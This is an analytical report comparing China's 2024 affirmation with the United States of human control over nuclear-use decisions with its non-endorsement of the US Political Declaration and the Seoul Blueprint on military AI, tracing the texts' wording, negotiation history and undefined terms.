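# Why China accepted nuclear human-control language with the United States but did not endorse the Political Declaration and the Seoul Blueprint on military AI

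## The declarations, the summits and the question they raise

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) for work that ranges from sorting satellite images to steering drones, and since early 2023 governments have tried to agree on how militaries should use it. They have produced a handful of short texts without legal force, but no treaty. The texts are a declaration that the United States drafted, documents from three international summits, resolutions of the UN General Assembly, and one sentence that the US and Chinese presidents affirmed at a meeting in Peru. China has endorsed only some of them.

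China's choices in the autumn of 2024 are the hardest to reconcile. On 10 September, a summit in Seoul on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), part of a series that began in The Hague in 2023, closed with a Blueprint for Action (the Seoul Blueprint). In the fifth paragraph of that document, REAIM's *Responsible AI in the Military Domain* (2024), the endorsing states called it "especially crucial" that humans stay in control of, and involved in, "all actions critical to informing and executing" a state's decisions about using nuclear weapons. China sent a government representative to Seoul, the German broadcaster DW reported, but did not back the document. On 16 November, Xi Jinping met Joe Biden in Lima. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), both presidents affirmed a need to "maintain human control over the decision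 to use nuclear weapons" (the Lima statement).

Within ten weeks, China did not endorse one promise about human control of nuclear weapons but made another, and the United States supported both. Neither promise was legally binding, so fear of a binding obligation cannot by itself explain the difference. The explanation might lie in how much each text covers, the setting in which states agreed to it, and who wrote it. It is also possible that none of these mattered much, and that China had more to gain from a promise to Washington in November than from one in Seoul in September.

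The nuclear clause is part of one of the Seoul Blueprint's twenty paragraphs, and states could not endorse it separately. China's absence from the list of endorsing states therefore does not prove that it objected to the clause.

### Who produced which text

The Netherlands hosted the first REAIM summit on 15 and 16 February 2023, with South Korea as co-host, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *REAIM 2023* (2023). The summit ended with a general text, the Call to Action. Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* reports that 57 participating states agreed to it, including China and every other permanent member of the UN Security Council except Russia. Courthouse News' *Countries sign military AI pact at historic summit, but is it enough?* puts the total at 60 and also lists China.

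The United States presented its own Political Declaration on military AI at the same summit. In November 2023 it launched a revised version containing ten measures, with 45 other states endorsing it according to the U.S. State Department's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023).

China did not endorse the Political Declaration, though some web pages list it as a supporter. Wang reported at the time, in *US-led AI declaration on responsible military use sees 45 countries join*, that China was "notably absent". The number of endorsers rose to 47 later that month, according to Vergun (2023) in *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries*, and to 54 by March 2024, but China was not among the new endorsers. The mistake probably comes from confusion with the Call to Action, which China did endorse and which appeared in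 the same city in the same week, on the same subject.

South Korea produced the Seoul Blueprint with its co-hosts, the Netherlands, Singapore, Kenya and the United Kingdom, although it is often mistaken for an American document. According to DW, they shared the work to keep any single nation from dominating the discussion. The United States was one of 61 endorsers, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit* (2024). The Blueprint mentions the Political Declaration only in paragraph 19, in a list of initiatives that also includes UN bodies and the expert group on autonomous weapons in Geneva.

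According to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada, 96 countries sent representatives to the Seoul summit, and 30 of them, including China, did not endorse the Blueprint. India and Israel also attended without endorsing it. The organisers had not invited Russia, because of its invasion of Ukraine. News reports from Seoul have added to the confusion: the Manila Times (2024) described a summit of nearly 100 countries, "including the United States, China and Ukraine", that adopted the Blueprint, and a hurried reader would conclude that China had adopted it too.

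In order of date, the texts and meetings run as follows.

| Date | Text or meeting | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Political Declaration, first version | Did not endorse | Drafted it |
| 16 February 2023 | Call to Action, REAIM summit in The Hague | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| November 2023 | Political Declaration, revised version | Did not endorse | Drafted and endorsed it |
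| 14 May 2024 | US–China government talks on AI, Geneva | Took part | Took part |
| 10 September 2024 | Seoul Blueprint, second REAIM summit | Attended, did not endorse | Endorsed |
| 16 November 2024 | Lima statement | Affirmed | Affirmed |
| 1 December 2025 | UN General Assembly resolution 80/23, on AI in nuclear command systems | Abstained | Voted against |
| February 2026 | A Coruña Declaration, third REAIM summit | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
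| September 2026 | Trump–Xi meeting, Washington: a channel for urgent messages about AI incidents | Agreed | Agreed |
| 19 November 2026 | Trump–Xi meeting, Shenzhen: humans in military AI decisions, by a US official's spoken account | Own account speaks of AI in general | Nothing in writing |

Through the Lima meeting, the United States seemed to take the initiative and China seemed selective about what it accepted, but this pattern did not last. In December 2025 the United States opposed a resolution on which China abstained, and Spain's list of 45 states for REAIM's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) includes neither country. An explanation of China's conduct in 2024 therefore has to allow for the possibility that large military powers generally dislike this kind of text, and that the United States was temporarily an exception.

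### What a state takes on when it affirms, endorses or votes

A non-binding declaration is a public text in which governments state how they intend to behave. Parliaments do not ratify it, and a state that ignores it breaks no law. *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes the Political Declaration as neither a binding treaty nor a detailed framework for regulation. Newspapers often write that states "signed" such texts, which makes them sound more like treaties than they are.

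Breaking such a promise can have political consequences, because other governments can quote it back, and so can a state's own officials in domestic policy debates. Governments seem to take this seriously. Four of the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty voted against resolution 80/23, although it could not bind them. Mennesson and Harjani (2026), in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, infer that these states wanted to guard against the expectations that even a non-binding resolution can create. The votes alone do not prove that motive, but a government would have had little reason to oppose a text it considered meaningless.

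The Lima statement rests on a readout, a government's own published account of a meeting. The other side does not sign it and may publish a different account. The American readout attaches no deadline, reporting duty or follow-up meeting to the sentence on nuclear weapons. That sentence carries weight because of the rank of the two men who affirmed it and because others can now cite it. The UN General Assembly did so in the preamble to resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), where it took note of the affirmation that China and the United States had made on 16 November 2024 and urged other states to make similar ones.

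An official's remark after a meeting is weaker still. On 20 November 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that Donald Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the talks contained the agreement. ("SI", for superintelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI.) The Chinese state news agency, Xinhua, reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should ensure that AI remains under human control, but the Xinhua passage included in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) does not mention military decisions. On that evidence, the Shenzhen talks did not produce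 a statement like the one from Lima.

A state that endorses a text is listed as a supporter and accepts the whole document, including the paragraphs it likes least, and sometimes a programme of work as well. Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024) describes how the endorsers of the Political Declaration met in March 2024, with 161 participants from 60 countries, and planned three working groups. The Call to Action was less demanding. DW called it "modest" and noted that it contained no legal commitment to act. A state that does not endorse a text need not explain why, which is one reason China's motives in Seoul are hard to establish.

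General Assembly votes leave a fuller record than summit endorsements, because the UN publishes whether each member voted for a resolution, voted against it, abstained or stayed away. Resolution 80/23 passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. It demanded human control and oversight over nuclear command systems, and urged nuclear-armed states that had not yet done so to publish policies to that effect. China abstained, neither supporting nor opposing the text. The resolution is not binding, despite the word "demands", but it is addressed to all UN members, however they voted, whereas the Seoul Blueprint places no expectations on states that did not endorse it. The Assembly also put the subject on its agenda for 2026.

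China is not the only nuclear power to accept human control in one document and hold back from it in another. France and the United Kingdom endorsed the Seoul Blueprint, including its nuclear clause, and fifteen months later voted against resolution 80/23. Pakistan abstained on the resolution and then endorsed the A Coruña Declaration. Governments respond to the wording and setting of each text, and "human control" can mean much more in one text than in another.

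### The launch decision and the systems around it

How much the human-control language means depends on which part of a nuclear decision it covers. The systems that warn of an attack, inform leaders and carry their orders are usually called nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3. Mennesson and Harjani list its functions as situational awareness, planning, decision-making, force management and the execution of commands.

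In a crisis, the process would run roughly in this order. Satellites and radars detect something that may be a missile. Computers and officers judge whether it is real, where it came from and where it is heading. Staff then bring the leader an assessment and options, and the leader decides whether to use nuclear weapons. If the leader orders a launch, the communications network sends the order to crews in submarines, silos or aircraft, who check that it is genuine and carry it out. The decision to launch is only one step in this chain and may be brief. Some nuclear postures allow launch on warning, before the incoming warheads have landed, which leaves the leader with little to rely on besides the sensors and the advice.

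*Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Su, Chernavskikh and Wan, 2025) identifies potential uses of AI in early warning, intelligence and reconnaissance, in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), and in missiles and other delivery systems. It also includes conventional weapons with "counterforce potential", meaning those that could destroy an opponent's nuclear forces. A promise about nuclear command would not cover these conventional weapons.

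Specialists worry mostly about risks that arise before anyone decides whether to use nuclear weapons. Real nuclear attacks have been so rare that there is very little data for training a warning system, and Mennesson and Harjani note that a model that does well in simulations may still fail in operation, for instance by raising a false alarm. An adversary could tamper with the training data so that the system misses a particular threat. Operators under pressure may trust a machine's recommendation because it looks more objective than a colleague's. If AI speeds up each step, the people involved have less time to question what they see.

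Suppose that a program wrongly classifies a radar signal as an incoming missile, staff pass on the warning unchecked, and a president orders a launch in response. This would satisfy the wording of the Lima statement, because a human made the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Seoul clause is harder to satisfy because it requires human control and involvement in the actions critical to *informing* the decision as well as those critical to executing it. Resolution 80/23 applies to the whole command system, including its AI components, and the Assembly asked for "oversight" as well as control.

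None of the three texts specifies where in that chain a human would have to be to count as in control. Robin Geiss, who heads the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, said in October 2026 that AI is spreading into early warning, information gathering and reconnaissance, and that "it's quite difficult to say at which point we're actually really losing control" (ETV Bharat, *New UN Initiative Will Aim To Tackle The Military Uses Of AI*, 2026).

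## What China agreed to in Lima in November 2024

Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, alongside a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. The White House readout of the meeting covers AI in the fifth of its eight paragraphs, after drug trafficking and military contacts and before Ukraine and Taiwan.

That paragraph has three sentences. In the first, the presidents agreed that they should address AI's risks, make it safer and cooperate on it internationally. In the second, the Lima statement, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". In the third, they called for considering the dangers of military AI carefully and developing it "in a prudent and responsible manner".

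The Lima statement does not mention AI. It reads as a promise about AI because of the sentences around it and because Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, presented it that way to reporters the same day. In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), he called it a statement about "the intersection of artificial intelligence and nuclear doctrine". The Chinese state news agency Xinhua made the link explicit in *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024), which added the words "instead of AI" when reporting that the two men stressed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

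### The American and Chinese accounts compared

On 17 November, the Chinese foreign ministry published two English accounts of the meeting. The first, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), mostly covers Xi's views on Taiwan, trade and the state of the relationship. Near the end, it reports that the two presidents "stressed" the need for human control, and the wording after that verb is identical to the American version. The rest of the AI passage covers the dialogue between the two governments, their support for each other's UN resolutions, and international cooperation, but omits the American version's sentence on military AI and its references to AI's risks and safety.

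The Chinese-language text, which Han and Yang reported for Xinhua, makes the same points in the same order but in a single sentence. Its last clause is the nuclear promise, 应维持由人类控制核武器使用的决定, roughly "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons should be maintained". The clause has no equivalent of "stressed", so the ministry's English is a little more emphatic. The clause can also be read to mean that the two countries should keep to a decision that humans control the use of nuclear weapons, a reading the English version rules out.

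The spokesperson for China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs issued a second account, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), about three and a half hours after the first, going by the times on the ministry's website. Its list of "common understandings" includes everything the first account left out, such as the need to "adopt a prudent and responsible attitude when developing AI for the military domain".

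| Account | Verb for the nuclear promise | AI risks and safety | Prudence in military AI | Place in the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House readout | "affirmed" | Included | Separate sentence after the nuclear one | Middle |
| Chinese ministry, first account | "stressed" | Absent | Absent | Last point before the closing remarks |
| Han and Yang, in Chinese | "should" (应) | Absent | Absent | Last point before the closing remarks |
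| Chinese ministry, spokesperson's overview | "affirmed" | Included | Same sentence as the nuclear promise | End of the common understandings, before the disagreements |

The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, suggested that China's reluctance might explain why the nuclear line came last in the main body of the Chinese readout. The placement is weak evidence of reluctance, because the readout gives Xi's views first, then Biden's, and leaves everything the two men agreed on until the end. The seven guiding principles for the relationship, which Xi praised at the start of the meeting, also appear in that final part.

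In Lima, China accepted both the nuclear promise and a sentence on military AI as a whole, which asks only for care and prudence. The spokesperson's overview includes that sentence, but the Chinese-language report leaves it out, so someone who read only the report could conclude that China had accepted nothing on military AI beyond the nuclear promise. The ministry may have wanted to keep the subject out of its main text, or an editor may have shortened the paragraph.

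### How the two governments arrived at the sentence

The promise started as American policy. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, an advisory body led by Eric Schmidt, recommended restrictions on the use of AI in decisions to employ nuclear weapons. Chris McGuire, then at the White House, suggested that the government publicly rule out letting AI make such decisions. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a conversation with two former Biden administration officials, he recalled that people at the Defense Department found the idea "weird" and asked why anyone would do such a thing. He thinks the promise got into the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the administration's main statement of nuclear policy, partly because officials had bigger things to argue about. The Review committed the United States to "maintain a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's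 decisions to begin or end the use of nuclear weapons.

Britain, France and the United States made a similar commitment in a 2022 working paper submitted to the UN, promising "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" about nuclear use. Shanahan (2025) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that this paper does not mention AI either.

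Washington then tried to bring in the other nuclear powers. Deccan Herald's *US will try to bring China into arms control talks* reported that Sullivan had publicly suggested they could agree to keep "a human in the loop for command, control and deployment of nuclear weapons". The first serious attempt with China came before the Biden–Xi summit of November 2023 in Woodside, California. Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon* cites press reports indicating that the United States wanted an agreement to keep autonomy out of nuclear command and control, or at least a formal dialogue on the subject. The South China Morning Post, citing unidentified sources, reported that the presidents were set to pledge a ban.

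They did neither, and Biden's aides said only that Sullivan would keep talking with Wang Yi, China's chief foreign affairs official. The same month, the United States removed its own nuclear clause from the Political Declaration. At Woodside, the two presidents did agree to hold government talks on AI risk in general. Sullivan said he and his Chinese counterpart had prepared that agreement for them.

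Contacts on nuclear weapons went badly in the following months. According to Asia Financial's *US asks China to declare AI will never control its nuclear arms*, a State Department spokesperson said that Beijing had "declined a follow-on meeting" after an arms control meeting in November 2023 and had not responded in substance to American suggestions. However, the same article reports that officials resumed nuclear discussions in January 2024 as part of restoring military contacts.

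On 26 April 2024 the US Secretary of State, Antony Blinken, and Wang agreed to hold the AI talks within weeks, according to Silicon UK's *US Urges No AI Control Of Nuclear Weapons*. A few days later Paul Dean, an arms control official at the State Department, said publicly that Washington "would welcome a similar statement by China and the Russian Federation", as quoted in Slashdot's *US Official Urges China, Russia To Declare AI Will Not Control Nuclear*. He added that such a statement would be especially welcome from all five permanent members of the Security Council. OODA Loop's *US official urges China, Russia to declare only humans, not AI* (2024) noted that he spoke shortly before the first bilateral talks on AI.

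Those talks took place in Geneva on 14 May. Sullivan later described them in the Indian newspaper Mint as an extended session of diplomats and experts on AI risks, the first of its kind. The session did not "produce any significant results", but the two sides identified areas of risk that needed more work. Sullivan did not say whether these included nuclear weapons, so it is unclear how much the Geneva meeting contributed to the Lima statement.

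By the end of the summer, China had still not committed to keeping decisions on nuclear use in human hands. GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* (2024), published the day the Seoul summit closed, reported that the White House had earlier disclosed China's refusal. It quoted Tarun Chhabra, a technology official at the National Security Council, who said that "all countries around the world should sign up". Fortune ran the AFP report from Seoul under the headline *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024), which would have looked out of date about ten weeks later, when China agreed in Lima that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

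Sullivan's later accounts make it very unlikely that the presidents reached the agreement on the spot in Lima, as some coverage suggested. According to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* (2024), they "hashed out the agreement" in a 90-minute meeting after months of reported resistance. But Sullivan wrote in Mint that the sentence had taken "more than a year of negotiation", and in PBS's *Fmr. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on China* (2026) he said "nearly a year". Pranay Vaddi, formerly the senior director for arms control at the National Security Council, told ChinaTalk that the United States had worked on it for "a couple of years". Sullivan and Vaddi may be counting from different starting points. The Woodside summit was almost exactly a year before Lima, and the American pledge that officials wanted China to match dates from 2022.

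### Whose account this is

Almost everything known about the bargaining comes from Americans. Biden administration officials are the source for reports of the Chinese refusals, the declined meeting, the modest results in Geneva and the length of the negotiation, in some cases through a journalist who did not name them. These officials had reasons to tell the story this way. In the spring of 2024, describing China as reluctant put pressure on Beijing. After Lima, describing the negotiation as long made its one-sentence result look like more of an achievement.

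The two Chinese texts from 17 November contain no rival version. They describe the AI dialogue as "candid and constructive" and do not mention a dispute over the nuclear sentence or identify who proposed it. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that the foreign ministry did not immediately respond to a request that day. When a reporter asked Sullivan whether Beijing had changed its position since Seoul, he said he could not speak to its decision-making: "You'd have to go to them on it." Pressed again, he said only that the two sides had not had this agreement at Woodside and now did.

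China did not endorse the Seoul Blueprint, and NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) reported that it had not made a statement like the Lima one before. These facts do not depend on American recollections. They fit the American account of Chinese reluctance but do not show what China was reluctant about. Experts told GZERO Media that China had already signalled at the UN that powerful weapons should stay under human control, while avoiding direct official statements about it. China may therefore have had little objection to the principle, but objected to the form of the promise or to making it at American request.

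Sullivan's explanation is that the Chinese are sceptical of American proposals for reducing risk, and that an agreement would have separated China from Russia, which had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies. His account is plausible, and he took part in the negotiations, though on the American side.

### What the sentence leaves undefined

Neither government has attached definitions to the Lima statement, and most of its important words could bear more than one meaning.

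"Maintain" implies that human control already exists, so a government that believes humans control its nuclear weapons today can affirm the need to maintain that control without changing any procedure. The statement does not define "human control", which could mean that a person examines the evidence and chooses among several responses, or that a person can stop a response a machine has prepared. It also does not specify who that person is. The American pledge of 2022 refers to decisions by the president, but under the Lima wording the person could be an officer to whom a leader has delegated authority.

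A decision to use nuclear weapons follows a long chain of warning and advice, though Shanahan, a retired American general, writes that people often picture it as a single dramatic choice by a head of state. Whether the Lima statement covers any of that chain depends on how far back "the decision" extends.

The word "use" raises a similar problem once a nuclear war has begun. McGuire thinks a human must make the first decision to use nuclear weapons. After that, he expects people to delegate, and AI to make many decisions, "potentially even including employment decisions". Vaddi imagined a president approving an overall plan of attack, after which autonomous systems already in the region would find and strike their targets. He was thinking decades ahead, and said the United States has no such autonomy in its nuclear delivery systems now. In his example, a human would have made one decision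 to use nuclear weapons, and the Lima statement refers to "the decision" in the singular.

Descriptions of the statement often overstate it. On PBS, Sullivan said the two countries had agreed to ensure, "as a matter of policy", that the decision to use nuclear weapons would never pass to AI. Free Malaysia Today's *Biden, Xi agree they won't give AI control over nuclear weapons* reported a promise that neither country would turn over "control of nuclear weapons" to AI programmes, which is broader than control of that decision. A photo caption in Shanahan's article extends the agreement to the "authorization or execution" of launches, although the presidents did not mention execution. Vaddi was more careful, saying he "wouldn't call it an agreement", but he took the matching sentences in the two readouts as a sign that both countries had the same intent. He thought that counted as a win by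 the standards of US–Chinese arms control diplomacy.

Checking compliance would be difficult even with agreed definitions. Sullivan has observed that inspectors can count missiles and warheads, but that it is much harder to count algorithms or work out everything an algorithm can do. Vaddi said that to make the commitment real, each side would need to know how the other's military uses AI, and militaries guard that information closely. The Lima statement did not create a body where the two sides could ask each other about it. Sullivan told reporters that he was not predicting further steps, and he answered "No, obviously not" when asked whether he had any assurance that the incoming Trump administration would carry the agreement forward.

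### How the three-power commitment differs

The pledge by the United States, Britain and France is broader than the Lima statement because it also covers actions that inform or execute a decision to use nuclear weapons. Early warning, attack assessment and the preparation of options would all seem to count as informing a decision. Transmitting the order and launching the weapons would count as executing it. The Seoul Blueprint's nuclear clause later used nearly the same words as the pledge. Vaddi called the Lima statement "much simpler" and "less expansive" than the American pledge.

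The broader promise does not ban AI from nuclear command systems. McGuire said people sometimes misstate the American position as "no AI in NC3", which he called "profoundly wrong". He thinks AI belongs throughout those systems and will greatly improve early warning, so long as the president keeps the decision to use nuclear weapons. In March 2025 testimony that Shanahan quotes, the head of US Strategic Command, General Anthony Cotton, told a Senate subcommittee that his command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making" and that AI would remain subordinate to human authority.

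The three governments did not define "critical", say how much human involvement is enough, or provide any means of verifying their commitment. Outsiders can ask more about this commitment than about the Lima statement, but the governments are not obliged to answer.

### An AI warning and six minutes to decide

A hypothetical case illustrates the difference. A country's satellites detect heat that may be from missile launches. An AI program classifies the signals as eight missiles heading for the country's nuclear bases and estimates that they will land in twenty minutes. A second program works out which of the country's own weapons would survive, compares possible responses, and recommends the one it rates highest, an immediate strike on the attacker's remaining missiles. The officers on duty pass on the warning and the recommendation without seeing the raw signals or the options the program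 rejected. With about six minutes left to decide, the leader asks for the system's confidence level, is told it is 97 per cent, and approves the strike, which crews then carry out.

Under the ordinary meaning of the Lima wording, the country has kept its promise, because a human decided to use nuclear weapons and could have refused. The Lima statement sets no requirements for the quality of the warning, the number of options or the time available. Neither the American nor the Chinese account adopts a stricter meaning of control, though one could reasonably argue that a leader with a single option, six minutes and no way to check the evidence is not really in control.

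The three-power wording leads to a different result. Detecting the attack, judging its size and choosing which response to recommend were all critical to informing the leader's decision, and software did nearly all of that work. The officers relayed conclusions they had no way to examine. It is hard to call this human control of those actions, even though humans sat at the consoles throughout.

The country could still argue that the officers were "involved", that engineers had tested the programs for years, or that the recommendation was not critical because the leader could have asked for another. None of these arguments is absurd when the key terms are undefined, so the case only arguably breaks the broader promise.

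If the officers had to compare the warning with data from a separate radar and could reject the warning, and if human planners had prepared three alternatives for the leader, the three-power commitment would be much easier to satisfy. The Lima statement does not distinguish between a leader who receives checked information and one who approves whatever appears on the screen, because a human makes the decision in both cases.

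The 2022 US strategy for linking sensors and commanders across the armed services, Joint All-Domain Command and Control, relies on AI to sort and analyse incoming information. It also includes an effort to integrate nuclear command, control and communications, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). Shanahan wrote in 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems or formal decision procedures, which is difficult to square with McGuire's view that AI has to be part of them. But Shanahan thought it "all but certain" that AI would enter neighbouring systems, such as intelligence sensors and conventional weapons, and influence nuclear decisions from there. A leader might then not know that AI had shaped the advice they received.

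Six minutes is also plausible, since Shanahan notes that launch on warning may leave a leader only minutes. Vaddi sees a possible benefit from AI here, because faster detection could give a president more time to think. Whether AI strengthens or weakens human control in a crisis depends on how the country uses the extra time, and the Lima statement places no conditions on that.

### A first step and an easy promise

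The case for the Lima statement rests mainly on who made it. McGuire said that the Chinese are "rarely willing to say anything on nuclear policy", and Sullivan called the statement China's first agreement with the United States on AI and nuclear weapons. A commentary from CEPA, a Washington think tank, expressed surprise that the two rivals were discussing such things at all, and inferred from Sullivan's briefing that the talks had been much deeper than outsiders had guessed. Sullivan said "you need to start somewhere" and described the statement as a simple principle that the two governments could build on.

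The case against the Lima statement is that it ruled out something neither government had planned to do. Sullivan conceded this on the day, telling reporters he was not suggesting that anyone was about to hand nuclear weapons over to AI. In 2026 he described the sentence as "relatively low hanging fruit". Shanahan welcomed the statement, but he regards automated launch authority as one of the easiest risks to prohibit as well as one of the gravest. The Lima wording mostly does not cover the subtler dangers he describes, such as hidden errors, misplaced trust and AI that influences intelligence before it reaches a leader.

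These judgments are compatible. Two rivals can take a real diplomatic step by promising not to do something they never meant to do, whether or not China gave anything up by making the promise. But the step would matter more if others followed, and in February 2026, fifteen months after Lima, Sullivan was still urging Trump and Xi to direct their officials to begin talks on AI risk.

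## What China declined to endorse: the Political Declaration, the Seoul Blueprint and the A Coruña text

The Lima statement is a single sentence, while the three texts on military AI that China declined to endorse contain at least ten points each. Of those three, only the Seoul Blueprint mentions nuclear weapons. China did endorse a fourth text, the Call to Action from the Hague summit of February 2023, so any point that also appears in it is unlikely to be why China later declined the other three.

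### The Call to Action, which China accepted

The Call to Action (REAIM 2023) has 25 points. In the first sixteen, the supporters mostly say what they recognise or consider important, and the other nine are the call itself. The supporters promise very little about their own conduct. They "will work to ensure that humans remain responsible and accountable" for decisions made with AI, and they commit to continuing an international dialogue. Otherwise they invite states to write national strategies, encourage companies to share good practice, and support research at universities and think tanks.

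The twelfth point calls for appropriate safeguards and human oversight that take into account people's limited time and capacity. According to the eighth, a military that adopts AI too late may be at a disadvantage, and one that adopts it before proper testing may cause accidental harm. A government that wants AI in its armed forces, as China's does, could easily accept both points.

Sterling (2023), in *U.S., China, other nations urge 'responsible' use of military AI*, reported that human rights experts and academics complained that the text ignored AI-guided drones and the risk that AI could escalate a conflict. The preamble does list unintended escalation among the world's concerns, but none of the 25 points proposes a way to prevent it.

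When the United States put forward its own framework in The Hague, China was already recommending work through the UN, according to Reuters' *US, China, other nations urge 'responsible' use of military artificial intelligence*. China still endorsed the Call to Action, so its preference for the UN did not rule out endorsing a text from a summit held by invitation.

### Ten measures and six undertakings in the Political Declaration

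The Political Declaration reads more like a set of instructions to defence ministries. In the November 2023 version, which AGORA's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy* (2023) reproduces, the endorsing states agree that they should:

- have their armed forces adopt and apply the principles;
- take steps such as legal reviews to keep military AI within international law, and consider how AI could better protect civilians;
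- have senior officials oversee the development and deployment of high-consequence systems, including weapons;
- minimise unintended bias;
- make sure that the people who develop, deploy and use the systems take appropriate care;
- use methods, data and documentation that their own defence personnel can audit;
- train the people who use a system, or approve its use, to understand its limits and not to trust it too readily;
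- give each system an explicit and well-defined use;
- test systems rigorously for that use throughout their lives, and monitor any that go on learning;
- build in safeguards against failure, such as the ability to disengage or switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

The text then lists six things endorsers "will" do. They will carry out the ten measures, publicise their commitment and release "appropriate information" about how they are meeting it, and support other efforts towards responsible use. They will also keep talking to each other, refine the measures or add new ones, and promote them to the rest of the world.

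The last two undertakings go well beyond the Call to Action. An endorser joins a process without knowing what measures may come later, and it agrees to help find support for the Declaration among other governments. If China had endorsed it in 2023, its diplomats would have been committed to promoting a text that Washington drafted.

The Declaration's measures are broad but leave governments much discretion. Steene and Jenks (2023) comment on each measure in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, and Steene, a Pentagon adviser on autonomous weapons, helped to develop the Declaration. They explain that "military AI capabilities" covers everything from weapons to payroll, recruitment and intelligence analysis. But the audit measure concerns only a state's own defence personnel and gives outsiders no right to inspect. The bias measure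 covers only "unintended" bias because a military may want some bias, for instance to promote more air defence officers. Senior officials should oversee the development and deployment of high-consequence systems, but the measure does not cover their use.

The paper traces the bias measure to the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI and cites the reviews a Pentagon directive requires for autonomous weapons as an example of senior oversight. The United States was therefore asking other countries to adopt practices it had largely adopted already.

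### How the Declaration lost its sponsor

Support for the Political Declaration grew quickly at first. Vice President Kamala Harris announced 32 endorsing states on 1 November 2023, according to Steene and Jenks. Fox Business' *US initiative for 'responsible' military use of AI picks up support* reports 31, probably because it leaves out the United States. Akin Gump noted that the number had reached 54 by March 2024, when the endorsers planned working groups chaired by Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal and the United States.

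Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)* reports that the Declaration process stopped when the US administration changed in 2025. Horowitz and Kahn's *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* also refers to the Declaration's work in the past tense and suggests that REAIM take over some of its training and assistance for other countries. Neither article reports a formal US withdrawal, so the text and its list of supporters probably still stand, but the United States no longer organises the meetings.

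The Trump administration's other documents make a revival look unlikely. Just Security reports that the Pentagon's AI strategy of 9 January 2026 mentions responsible AI only in a subtitle, calls for "hard-nosed realism" in place of "utopian idealism", and sets lawfulness as the only limit on the use of AI. Perry World House's *UNIDIR AI Policies for Defense and Security* (2026) describes a rapid shift from multilateral leadership under Biden to a more isolationist position under Trump, both driven by competition with China.

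### What the Seoul Blueprint added

The Seoul Blueprint (REAIM, 2024) has twenty points under three headings, which cover AI's effect on peace and security between states, how to put responsible military AI into practice, and how to govern it in future.

The nuclear clause is in the fifth point, under the first heading. That point begins with the need to stop AI from contributing to the spread of weapons of mass destruction, and says that AI should support arms control and disarmament. The nuclear clause then calls to "maintain human control and involvement" in every action critical to informing or executing "sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment", and adds that this does not affect the ultimate goal of a world free of nuclear weapons.

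The clause is a weaker commitment than news reports suggested. A single opening sentence introduces all twenty points, and in it the endorsers invite states, companies, universities and others to "affirm", "recognize" or "stress" them. The endorsers stress that human control is crucial but do not commit to maintaining it, whereas the United States, Britain and France promised in 2022 that they would. In this respect the clause is about as strong as the Lima statement, in which the two presidents affirmed the need for human control.

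Only three of the Blueprint's twenty points begin with the word "commit", and they cover further discussion of possible measures, cooperation on building other countries' expertise, and continued dialogue. China had already committed to dialogue in the Call to Action, so the Blueprint covered far more subjects than that document without committing states to much more.

The nuclear clause was the most conspicuous addition. DW's *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use* also highlighted the passage on weapons of mass destruction, which covers terrorist groups as well as states. Other additions include a list of uses that deserve particular attention, such as AI-enabled weapons, combat decision-support systems and cyber operations. The Call to Action said that humans remain accountable, while the Blueprint says that accountability "can never be transferred to machines". The Blueprint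 also calls for appropriate measures on human judgement and control over the use of force, and encourages legal reviews and confidence-building measures between states.

RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, considers the Blueprint's provisions on nuclear control, legal reviews and data governance especially important for developing norms. But the Blueprint is weaker on data than the Call to Action, which China had endorsed. The Call to Action said that states should establish adequate data governance from the early design phase, while the Blueprint's endorsers acknowledged only that they needed to discuss it further.

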